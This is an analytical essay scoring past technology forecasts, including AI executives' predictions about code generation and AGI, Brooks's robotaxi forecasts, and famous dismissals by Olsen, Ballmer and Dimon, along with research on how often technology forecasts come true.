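In mid-2026, Brooks also settled several predictions early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. In 2018 he had predicted that driverless taxis would reach ten major US cities no earlier than 2025. He was right, since Waymo served five in 2025 and passed ten in 2026. He had also predicted that they would reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities no earlier than 2028. He now counts that as correct because he can't see Waymo growing so much in 2027. That looks safe, since Waymo's 15 cities and the 15 more it lists as "up next" would make only 30.

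Other cases are harder to grade. Eighteen months earlier, Brooks had added a category called "hemming and hawing" for technologies that seem to have arrived well before he predicted but fall short of what everyone had promised. His first example is Waymo. He argues that its cars don't fully drive themselves because three groups of people help them: agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open.

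That is a fair description of how Waymo works, and it matters for the cost of a ride. But Brooks's 2018 list also predicted that a driverless taxi service in a major US city, with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points, would arrive no earlier than 2032, even within a restricted area. Anyone in San Francisco has been able to order a very similar service since 2024. Brooks accepted Waymo-style services with remote help when he judged the 50-city forecast, and by the same standard his 2032 forecast was about eight years too pessimistic. He wrote his definitions before the product existed, which gives him the same trouble that Cook's defenders have with smart glasses, though he admits it openly.

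The form of Brooks's forecasts also helped him. A "no earlier than" forecast comes true if the technology arrives late or never, so a cautious forecaster can often be right by choosing early dates. Brooks's "by" dates are a better test. He predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a sizable area by 2031, and now says this prediction is in "grave danger" because almost no city has considered the idea. He also found that he had been too optimistic about several robots and space flights, even though readers in 2018 had called some of his dates pessimistic.

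His next forecasts on driverless taxis are longer-term. He doesn't expect them on every street of Greenwich Village in New York before 2035.

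## AI company leaders on the pace of AI

Leaders of AI companies have also missed most of the deadlines they set for AI models, but usually by less than Musk missed his self-driving dates. Over the same period, most outside forecasters underestimated how fast the models would improve.

### Ninety percent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said he thought AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. In twelve months, he added, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code", though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, a check by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives the full wording.

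The first statement is a forecast with a deadline of September 2025. The second is too vague to score because it is only about what may happen, though people often repeat it without the "may".

When the deadline arrived, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. He later told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with, but added that this applied to many teams, "not uniformly". Redwood disagreed, estimating a little over seven months after the forecast that AI wrote about half of the lines Anthropic merged into its shared code. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The company-wide share came closer to 90% if it counted scripts that people run once and throw away, but few listeners would have understood the forecast to include those.

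Redwood relied on public statements and private conversations, so its figure was an informed guess. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* has since reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic considers that figure conservative, because it can't trace every line Claude wrote and because ordinary software generated some of the rest. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

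Amodei said "the code", though, not "Anthropic's code". Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). One partial measure comes from GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, where a programmer or an AI agent proposes a change by opening a "pull request". Agents opened 110 million of these in September 2026, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026).

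| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines merged at Anthropic that AI wrote | About 50% in October (Redwood's estimate) | Over 80% in May |
| New code at Google that AI generated and engineers approved | 50% in the fall | 75% in April |
| Code that AI generated or significantly assisted, in a survey of 1,149 technology professionals | 42% | |
| Pull requests on GitHub that AI agents started | | 17% in March, over 40% in September |

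The GitHub figures leave out code that AI wrote but a person submitted, so they probably understate AI's role. But they count proposals rather than lines of code, which could overstate it, because an agent can make many small proposals.

As worded, Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code missed its deadline, and 15 months later it is probably still not true of the world's code. If the forecast is applied only to Anthropic, it came true around May 2026, about eight months late, though this reading is generous because Anthropic's measured figure was 80%. On this reading, the milestone took about 14 months from the date of the forecast, within the nine to 15 months Redwood had expected.

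Redwood worried less about the missed date than about Amodei's claim to have met it. It also thought that reaching 90% would be less significant than it seemed, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

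### Altman, Musk and Schmidt

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in a January 2025 blog post that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and that they could materially change what companies produce. An agent is an AI program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores public predictions, counts this as a miss. Under the rule used here, the prediction is too vague to score, because Altman wrote "may" and gave no threshold for a material change. Programmers did start working with agents that year, after Anthropic released a test version of its agent Claude Code in February.

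Musk, who also founded the AI company xAI, was more definite. In March 2024 he wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". The prediction was wrong. In 2025 an AI model from Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but models still failed at much that capable adults do. By Anthropic's count, Claude succeeded at only about a quarter of the company's most open-ended programming tasks in late 2025, and at 76% by May 2026.

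By August 2026, the ledger listed five forecasts as settled. The only one that had come true was the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. All three settled forecasts by company leaders (Amodei, Altman and Musk) had failed. The ledger records "the loudest public predictions", so it has the same bias as any list of famous failures.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven $1 million Millennium problems, until about 2054. In November 2026, AI helped produce a computer-checked proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, according to *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (VentureBeat, 2026). The month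 before, OpenAI released 372 papers of new mathematical results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to build on these results once they understand them.

In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict this. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd, but it came true within about 15 months.

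In response to OpenAI's papers, Marcus reasonably complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) that OpenAI hadn't explained how its system worked or how often it failed. A computer can check a proof, so success in mathematics may not carry over to subjects where checking is harder. That is a good reason not to infer too much from the results, but Schmidt's forecast was about mathematics.

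### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd compared his own forecasts and those of AI company leaders, AI experts, the general public and superforecasters with what AI had done over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters are people picked for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Several of the numbers come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit research group. Todd joined the panel in August 2025.

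| Measure | Forecast for | What most forecasters expected | Todd's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | End of 2026 | Less than Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | End of 2026 | Well below Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | End of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
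| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | End of 2025 | 4% | | 5.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at a yearly rate | End of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The third row uses a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR rates each task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it, so "3 hours" refers to the person's time, not the AI's.

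Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had been furthest off, and that AI experts had done better but had still underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, and only slightly. He thinks his own forecasts were better than most, yet he had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open mathematical problem by the end of 2027. He may have been too optimistic about the leading companies' revenue, for which his median forecast was $225 billion by the end of 2026.

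He suggests that when leaders say something will happen in six months, readers should expect it in six to 18, or one to three times the stated time. Amodei's six months would then end between September 2025 and September 2026. On a generous reading, his forecast holds within that range for Anthropic's own code, but not for code in general.

AI company leaders can miss their deadlines and still be more accurate than other people. Amodei predicted six months and Anthropic needed about 14, a little over twice as long. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected to wait about 29 years for a result that took less than two.

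### How far to trust the comparison

Todd's essay is an informal comparison. Panel members answered fixed questions with numbers, while most leaders made remarks in interviews, so the result depends on which remarks are counted. Counting Musk's forecast of superhuman AI by the end of 2025 would make the leaders look worse than counting Schmidt's. Todd also has a stake in the result. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance by 2030 of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, and readers accused him of believing company hype.

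The measures in the table are also closely related, because better models both raise scores in mathematics and programming and bring in more revenue. The five rows are therefore closer to one test than to five separate ones. Anyone who habitually predicts fast progress will look accurate when progress is fast. The leaders are a selected group too, since people who expected AI to improve slowly were unlikely to start these companies or raise billions of dollars for them.

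Todd worked out the six-to-18-month rule after seeing the results, and it allows a wide margin. Under a factor of three, a two-year forecast could mean anything from two to six years. The rule would also have failed badly for Musk's forecasts about self-driving cars, which are AI products too.

An earlier tournament supports part of Todd's ranking. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" in 2060 and the median expert in 2046. This meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a person), answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult video game. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that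 the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by 2030 that AGI existed. The experts gave 3%, and the five AI specialists among them gave 9%.

Nobody can score these forecasts yet because the dates are still in the future, and the forecasters stopped updating them a month before ChatGPT came out. But the groups fall in the same order as Todd's, with superforecasters expecting the slowest progress and AI specialists the fastest. The institute warned in 2023 that there was little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects such as AI. The tournament did not compare company leaders as a group, so it does not test Todd's claim about them.

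Another survey casts doubt on his claim that almost everyone's forecasts were too slow. Epoch AI, a research group, helped analyze 421 people's forecasts of the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of the forecasters worked or studied in the field, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
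| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

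These forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath and too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. They had expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than Todd later forecast for the end of 2026. They were outsiders using public data, so people could predict how fast the models would improve without running an AI company.

Ed Zitron, one of the best-known critics, who argues that AI is a bubble, did worse. He said in November 2024 that Meta was dying and that big technology companies no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. The programmer Dan Luu checked a longer list of Zitron's predictions in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* and found that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were wrong. Luu chose Zitron because people cite him so often, so the results don't show how accurate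 sceptics are in general.

### Why the leaders came closer

AI company leaders see models before the public does. Altman has said that OpenAI had models more advanced than GPT-5 but lacked the computing capacity to release them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*). Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview, one of its strongest models, before outsiders could. When a leader with a few months' head start forecasts the next half year, part of the forecast describes models that already exist.

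Early access can't be the whole explanation, because Musk also saw Tesla's software before customers did, and the 421 survey respondents had no such access. Public trends probably helped more. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later the figure was about an hour and a half, and a year after that it was 12 hours. According to Anthropic, the length used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four, which is an eightfold increase per year.

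Forecasters who knew of such trends often didn't trust them. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also expected linear progress. When a score doubles at a steady pace, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, though the first gain looks trivial. Superforecasters usually do well by expecting things to continue as before, but here that habit led them to underestimate the pace of progress.

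A coding model is also useful long before it is reliable, because a programmer can accept its good suggestions and delete the bad ones, whereas a driverless taxi has to handle almost every situation. And Amodei could influence whether his forecast came true at Anthropic, by giving staff better tools and encouraging their use.

Scores on a benchmark, or standard test, are also easier to forecast than use in the wider world. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions and a score from 0% to 100% that companies compete to raise, while wider use depends on customers, budgets, laws and habits. An earlier study of Metaculus forecasts, published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Revenue has lately been an exception,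 since even the optimists in Epoch's survey guessed about half the true figure.

### Jobs and growth

Forecasts about jobs and the economy have been less accurate than forecasts about what models can do. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who then also worked for Google, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the US rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, and the ledger lists the forecast as a miss. That increase bears on his advice about training, but doesn't show whether deep learning reads scans better than radiologists.

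In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. This is hard to score because he said "could", and the five years don't end until May 2030. So far AI has had no large effect on employment or economic output, as Todd and most other forecasters expected. In September 2025 Altman said he could "easily imagine" AI doing 30% to 40% of the economy's tasks in the "not very distant future", but he gave no deadline.

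Programmers use AI more than almost anyone, but their faster coding has not produced an equal gain for their companies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared earlier and later adopters of AI tools using 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms. Coding productivity rose, but the gains only partly carried through to software output or employment. With agents, review was the bottleneck because colleagues took longer to check the code and sent more of it back. Anthropic reports the same problem internally.

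A leader can therefore forecast a model's abilities correctly and still be years off on its effects. Amodei's 90% forecast depended on both what the tools could do and how quickly companies adopted them.

### Forecasts still open

The table lists dated forecasts that nobody can settle yet. Those by Jensen Huang and Yann LeCun come from the ledger. Demis Hassabis's newer forecast comes from The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), and Shane Legg's from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

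| Who | Forecast | When it can be scored |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027 | July 2027 |
| Amodei | AI will beat people "in almost everything" by 2027 | End of 2027 |
| Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind, November 2026 | 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | January 2028 |
| Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, October 2026 | AGI within two to three years | October 2029 |
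| Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia | AI will pass every human test by 2029 | End of 2029 |
| Altman, September 2025 | By 2030, models will do things that people cannot | End of 2030 |
| LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, 2024 | Human-level AI is about a decade away | 2034 |

Altman's forecast may already have come true. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. VentureBeat notes, however, that people still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies. Hassabis has moved his deadline earlier, which is unusual. In 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, so the later end of his range has moved from 2035 to 2029.

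Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 will be the next big test of executive predictions. The company defines the term as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work by themselves for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies. In late 2025 Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* proposed, as a minimum test, checking at the start of July 2027 whether AI can do virtually all AI research and development without human help. It put the chance that Anthropic would be right at about 6%.

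Progress since then has been faster than Redwood's trend line. Redwood calculated that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour software tasks about half the time. METR rated Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more by the spring. But Anthropic said in June that Claude still fell well short of people in choosing which goals to pursue, so Redwood's test had still not been met.

Legg's forecast is the only one in the table with a probability, so nobody will be able to check the other leaders' calibration. He uses "Minimal AGI" to mean, roughly, a system that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can do. If it arrives before 2028, his Brier score will be (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12. If it does not, his score will be 0.65² = 0.42. A 50% forecast would score 0.25 either way.

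## Dismissals that failed and bold forecasts that came true

Most of the leaders in the preceding sections expected too much too soon. Others dismissed products that went on to sell in the hundreds of millions, and a few made bold forecasts that turned out right.

Undated dismissals are easier to prove wrong than undated promises such as Tim Cook's about augmented reality. A prediction that a product will never sell is wrong as soon as the product sells, but it can never be proved right, because the product might still sell later. This may be one reason why undated dismissals fill so many lists of bad predictions.

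### Ken Olsen on computers in the home

Ken Olsen co-founded Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) in 1957 and ran it until 1992. DEC made minicomputers, which were much smaller and cheaper than the mainframes of the time. Olsen supposedly told the World Future Society in Boston in 1977 that "there is no reason for any individual to have a computer in his home."

The evidence that Olsen said this is thin. *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote* (O'Toole, 2016) traces its fame to a 1984 book of experts' mistakes, which relied on David Ahl's account from 1982. Fred Shapiro found no record of the remark from around 1977, even in Time magazine, where many writers say it appeared. Ahl had wanted DEC to sell a personal computer, and Olsen had blocked the plan. In a 1984 magazine extract, Olsen makes almost the same remark at the DEC meeting where the plan was discussed. Ahl may have been remembering that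 meeting, which he had some reason to resent.

Olsen called the usual interpretation ridiculous when the management scholar Edgar Schein asked him about it in 2000. He had kept computers at home for years, and his wife played Scrabble on them. He said he had opposed only a computer that ran the whole household and even recorded what people took from the refrigerator at night. Snopes, a fact-checking site, accepts this and classes the quotation as a legend. But Olsen explained himself 23 years later, with his reputation at stake, and nobody has produced the text of the speech. Afifi-Sabet, in *There is no reason for any individual to have a computer*, argues that Olsen was wrong even on his own reading, given the rise of smart-home devices, though fully automated homes remain too expensive for most people.

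The 1977 remark can't be scored without a reliable record of its wording. As it is usually understood, it would be a miss, since about half of US households had a computer by 2000.

A 1983 quotation in Business Week is better evidence of what Olsen thought. "The personal computer will fall flat on its face in business," he said, arguing that users wanted to share files and have several people on one system. O'Toole found the quotation in an online excerpt and had not yet checked it in print. If it is accurate, Olsen's forecast was wrong, but he was right that companies wanted shared files, which they got by connecting personal computers in networks.

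In the Smithsonian's *Interview with Ken Olsen*, recorded in 1988, Olsen said that DEC had concentrated on linking computers together because hundreds of companies could build personal computers and DEC had nothing unique to add. He still believed that most people in an organization wanted a terminal, a screen and keyboard connected to a larger shared computer. DEC had its first quarterly loss in 1990, and Olsen left two years later at the board's request, according to the Los Angeles Times (2011). Compaq, a maker of personal computers, bought what remained of DEC in 1998 for $9.6 billion.

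### Steve Ballmer on the iPhone

USA Today's David Lieberman interviewed Steve Ballmer, then chief executive of Microsoft, on stage at the end of April 2007, two months before the iPhone went on sale. "There's no chance that the iPhone is going to get any significant market share," Ballmer said, according to Gruber (2007). He thought Apple might get 2% or 3% of the 1.3 billion phones sold each year, while he wanted Microsoft's software in 60% to 80% of them. People who repeat the quotation tend to leave out that he also said Apple might make a lot of money.

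Ballmer's 3% figure held up for longer than its reputation suggests. In October 2008, Apple had just shipped its 10 millionth iPhone of the year (Elmer-DeWitt, 2008, *Dumb iPhone predictions*), so its share of all phones was still below 1%. The research firm Gartner put that share at 2.9% in 2010 and 5% in 2011. In the third quarter of 2026, the iPhone's share of smartphone shipments passed 20% for the first time in a third quarter (Mendes, 2026, *iPhone hits record Q3 shipment share as global smartphone market plunges 20%*). Its share of all phones would be somewhat lower, because some people still buy simple ones, but still several times 3%.

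His forecast was wrong, and far off when measured by revenue. In the same quarter, Apple took 50% of the world's smartphone revenue (Levytam, 2026, *Apple Takes 59% of Global Tablet Revenue and 50% of Smartphone Revenue*). Samsung shipped more phones but took only 19%, according to a Korean news report (황, 2026, *애플, 3분기 글로벌 스마트폰 매출 점유율 50%⋯역대 최고*).

In 2016 Ballmer explained his mistake about the iPhone by saying he wished he had thought of having phone operators subsidize the price, according to BGR's *Steve Ballmer Finally Explains* (2016). In 2007, however, he had called the iPhone "a $500 subsidized item", so he already knew about subsidies but apparently didn't foresee how large they would become. In 2008, US customers who signed a two-year contract could buy the next model for $199.

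He also seems to have expected phones to develop as personal computers had. In the same interview, quoted in Fortune (2017), he asked whether he would trade 96% of the market for 4%, apparently comparing Windows with Apple's Mac. He was right that software available to many phone makers would reach far more people than Apple's. But that software was Google's Android, which he had also dismissed in November 2007, according to Fortune (2011). By 2013 Android was on nearly four in five smartphones sold, the share Ballmer had wanted for Microsoft. Microsoft's system ran on 3.7% of smartphones, according to MacDailyNews (2013), close to the share he had expected Apple to get.

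### Jamie Dimon on bitcoin

Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, called bitcoin a "fraud" at a banking conference on September 12, 2017. He also called it "worse than tulip bulbs", a reference to a Dutch price bubble of the 1630s, and said "it will blow up" (Roberts, 2017, *Jamie Dimon Beats Up on Bitcoin, Says It’s ‘a Fraud’*). At another event that day, he said the price could reach $100,000 before that happened (Fortune, 2017).

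Calling something a fraud is a judgment of what it is worth. The rest of what Dimon said mixes forecasts with a possibility.

| Date | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Bitcoin will "not survive" | Too vague to score |
| September 2017 | "It will blow up" | Too vague to score |
| September 2017 | It could reach $100,000 first | None: a possibility, though it happened in December 2024 |
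| September 2017 | Governments will crack down | Too vague to score |

CoinDesk (2017) reports the 2015 remark and puts bitcoin's price at the time at about $400. The price was about $4,200 before the "fraud" speech and about 19 times that in the fall of 2026. Anyone who sold on Dimon's advice missed a large gain, but a rising price doesn't refute a claim that an asset is a bubble, because prices rise in bubbles. Bitcoin also fell by more than 80% between December 2017 and December 2018, to below its price when Dimon spoke. A defender could call that blowing up, although the price later recovered. Dimon gave no date and didn't define collapse, so he can't be proved wrong. Still, each year that bitcoin survives is evidence against his forecast, as each year without everyday AR is evidence against Cook's.

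Dimon's forecast of a government crackdown has similar problems. According to one Fortune report, he said a crackdown was imminent, and according to another, he said it would come eventually. *Bitcoin Fans Are Firing Away at Jamie Dimon* (Shen, 2017) reported that China had already begun one and that bitcoin dipped below $3,000 that Friday. The United States later moved the other way. It approved investment funds that hold bitcoin in 2024 and passed its stablecoin law in 2025.

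Dimon said in January 2018 that he regretted calling bitcoin a "fraud". But he has so far been more accurate than Jack Dorsey about whether bitcoin would work as money, since few people pay with it.

### Gordon Moore on components per chip

In 1965, Gordon Moore was research director at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, and he later co-founded Intel. The largest chips then held about 60 electronic components. In an article published on April 19 of that year, Moore forecast that by 1975 the chips with the lowest cost per component would hold 65,000.

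Gordon Moore had plotted five points for the years 1959 to 1964, which showed the number of components on a chip doubling every year, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Ten more doublings would take 60 components to about 61,000. Moore expected the rate to hold in the short term and called the longer term "a bit more uncertain", but saw no reason why it should change much for at least ten years, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed*. That was about twice the period his data covered.

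*Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) plots a 16,384-bit memory for 1975. Moore later counted nine doublings over the decade, or about 31,000 components, instead of the ten he had forecast. Chips with 65,000 components arrived two or three years after his deadline, so the forecast was late under the scoring rule.

That verdict is harsh, because someone who assumed chips would keep gaining about ten components a year would have forecast 160 for 1975 and been wrong by a factor of nearly 200, while Moore was wrong by a factor of two. In 1975 he forecast that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years, and it stayed near that for decades. Chipmakers came to plan around this trend, known as Moore's law, which helped keep it going, but their planning can explain little of the growth in the first decade.

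Moore's 1965 article, *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, also predicted "home computers—or at least terminals connected to a central computer", automatic controls for cars, and portable communications equipment. It gave no dates for these forecasts. They appeared 12 years before Olsen's supposed remark and describe both the home computers he is famous for dismissing and the terminals he preferred.

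### Reed Hastings on streaming

Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix in 1997 to rent out films on DVD by mail. In a December 2002 interview with Wired, he said his dream was for Netflix to be a global entertainment distributor in 20 years. He told Inc. magazine in December 2005 that films over the internet were coming and would eventually be a big business, and that Netflix wanted to be ready "when video-on-demand happens". When the company announced its streaming service on January 16, 2007, Hastings said that mainstream adoption of online viewing "will take a number of years" because of content and technology obstacles.

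All of this happened, but Hastings was no more precise than Cook. The 2002 statement was a hope, and neither it nor the 2007 forecast had a firm deadline. The 2007 forecast can count as true if read loosely. By September 2011, Netflix had about 21 million US streaming subscribers and 14 million who rented discs. Discs brought in less than 0.5% of Netflix's revenue in 2022, and the company mailed its last one in September 2023.

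Hastings also had unusual control over the result. Netflix spent heavily on streaming rights and in 2011 began to charge separately for discs, a change that drove away 800,000 US subscribers in one quarter. Other companies had the same idea too early. In July 2000 the video-rental chain Blockbuster and the energy company Enron announced a 20-year partnership to deliver films to homes over the internet, but it ended eight months later.

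### What separates them

Moore had measurements from his own industry of the thing he was forecasting. He also forecast what engineers could make, not what the public would buy. Ballmer and Olsen had no comparable measurements for the new products, so they relied on what their existing customers wanted. In January 2007 Ballmer said the iPhone wouldn't appeal to business users because it had no keyboard. Olsen's office users wanted shared files.

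Both men also sold products that the newcomer threatened. The interest that makes chief executives sound optimistic about their own products can also make them sound unimpressed by a rival's. Other phone executives reacted much as Ballmer did. Jim Balsillie, who jointly ran the company behind the BlackBerry, said in February 2007 that calling the iPhone a sea change for his company would be an overstatement. The head of Symbian, whose software ran on Nokia phones, saw little threat from Android.

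Commercial interest can't fully explain why some forecasts failed and others came true. Five of the seven people in Elmer-DeWitt's collection of bad iPhone predictions were journalists or consultants who weren't selling phones. Moore and Hastings had commercial interests too, since Fairchild sold chips and Hastings was promoting a service he was about to launch or had just launched. Unlike Olsen and Ballmer, Hastings ran a company that would own the replacement for its product, so he could predict the end of the disc without predicting the end of Netflix.

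Ballmer and Olsen may also have believed what they said. Microsoft didn't sell phones with a redesigned operating system until late 2010, more than three years after the iPhone, and DEC committed itself to networks and terminals. Their companies would probably have moved faster if the two men had been dismissive only in public.

### The sample that a rate would need

The three dismissals and two successes can't show how often executives are right, because people remember all five for their striking outcomes. Suppose executives were right 90% of the time, but people repeated each miss 50 times as often as each success. Of every 100 forecasts, the ten misses would get 500 repetitions and the 90 successes would get 90, so about 85% of the quotations would be misses. TechRadar was still repeating two of the dismissals in 2026, when it used the Olsen and Ballmer lines in a quote-of-the-day series.

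People also tend to remember the forecasts that came true and forget the rest. Moore's 1965 article was one of a series by several specialists, under the heading "The experts look ahead". Scoring the whole series would be a better test of experts' forecasts at the time than scoring Moore's article alone, but hardly anyone remembers the others.

To measure how often executives' forecasts are right, researchers would need to choose a set of leaders in advance, without regard to what they predicted, and collect every dated forecast those leaders made. They could choose everyone who ran one of the 100 largest technology companies on January 1, 2010, including those whose companies later collapsed. They would search the same material for each leader, such as investor calls, shareholder letters and recorded talks. They would decide what each forecast meant before looking up its outcome, and count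 repeated forecasts once.

Dismissals need to be judged over the same period, and the length of that period can change the result. Ballmer's estimate of 2% or 3% was about right after three years but clearly wrong after five. The results also need to be compared with a base rate. Most new products never win a large share of their market, so an executive who dismissed every one would usually be right without any forecasting skill.

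Measuring a hit rate to within five percentage points takes about 400 forecasts with known outcomes, and more if forecasts by the same person tend to fail together. Hudson Labs' list of 151 predictions by Elon Musk shows that collecting one person's forecasts is feasible, but Musk was not chosen at random.

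## How often technology forecasts come true

Several researchers have collected technology forecasts from old books, government reports and magazines and checked them against what happened. Outside graders have found overall success rates from less than 10% to more than 75%, and some people who grade their own forecasts report even higher rates. Much of the difference comes from the graders' methods.

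### Computing does better than other fields

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a US research organization, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities grade the list. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), each expert rated every forecast on a five-point scale of "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?". About 45% of the forecasts counted as right, meaning their average rating was "Okay" or better.

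The experts gave some of their best ratings to forecasts about the business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and cheap worldwide communication, and some of their worst to forecasts about human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in each of the other fields. Albright thought this was because computers and communication equipment were already becoming steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. Gordon Moore had the same advantage when he made his 1965 forecast about chips.

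In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts for about 2020. The forecasts came from five sources, mostly from the 1990s, including a think tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average score was 0.76.

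| Subject of the forecast | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in sight | 0.50 |

The first three groups, which are about information, averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the other four, which are about physical effects. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but Kott and Perconti consider the reasons for it far from obvious.

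### Methods and time spans

The Tauri Group, a consulting firm that later became part of Bryce and worked for the US Defense Department, ran the largest checks of technology forecasts. It checked 310 forecasts in a first study and 1,055 in a 2012 extension, according to New Space Economy's *Bryce Tech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Its analysts took forecasts from published documents, kept those specific enough to check, and looked for evidence of whether and when each event had happened. They counted a forecast as successful if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

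*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time span made a significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than those based on judgment, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Kott and Perconti report that about 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range forecasts. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

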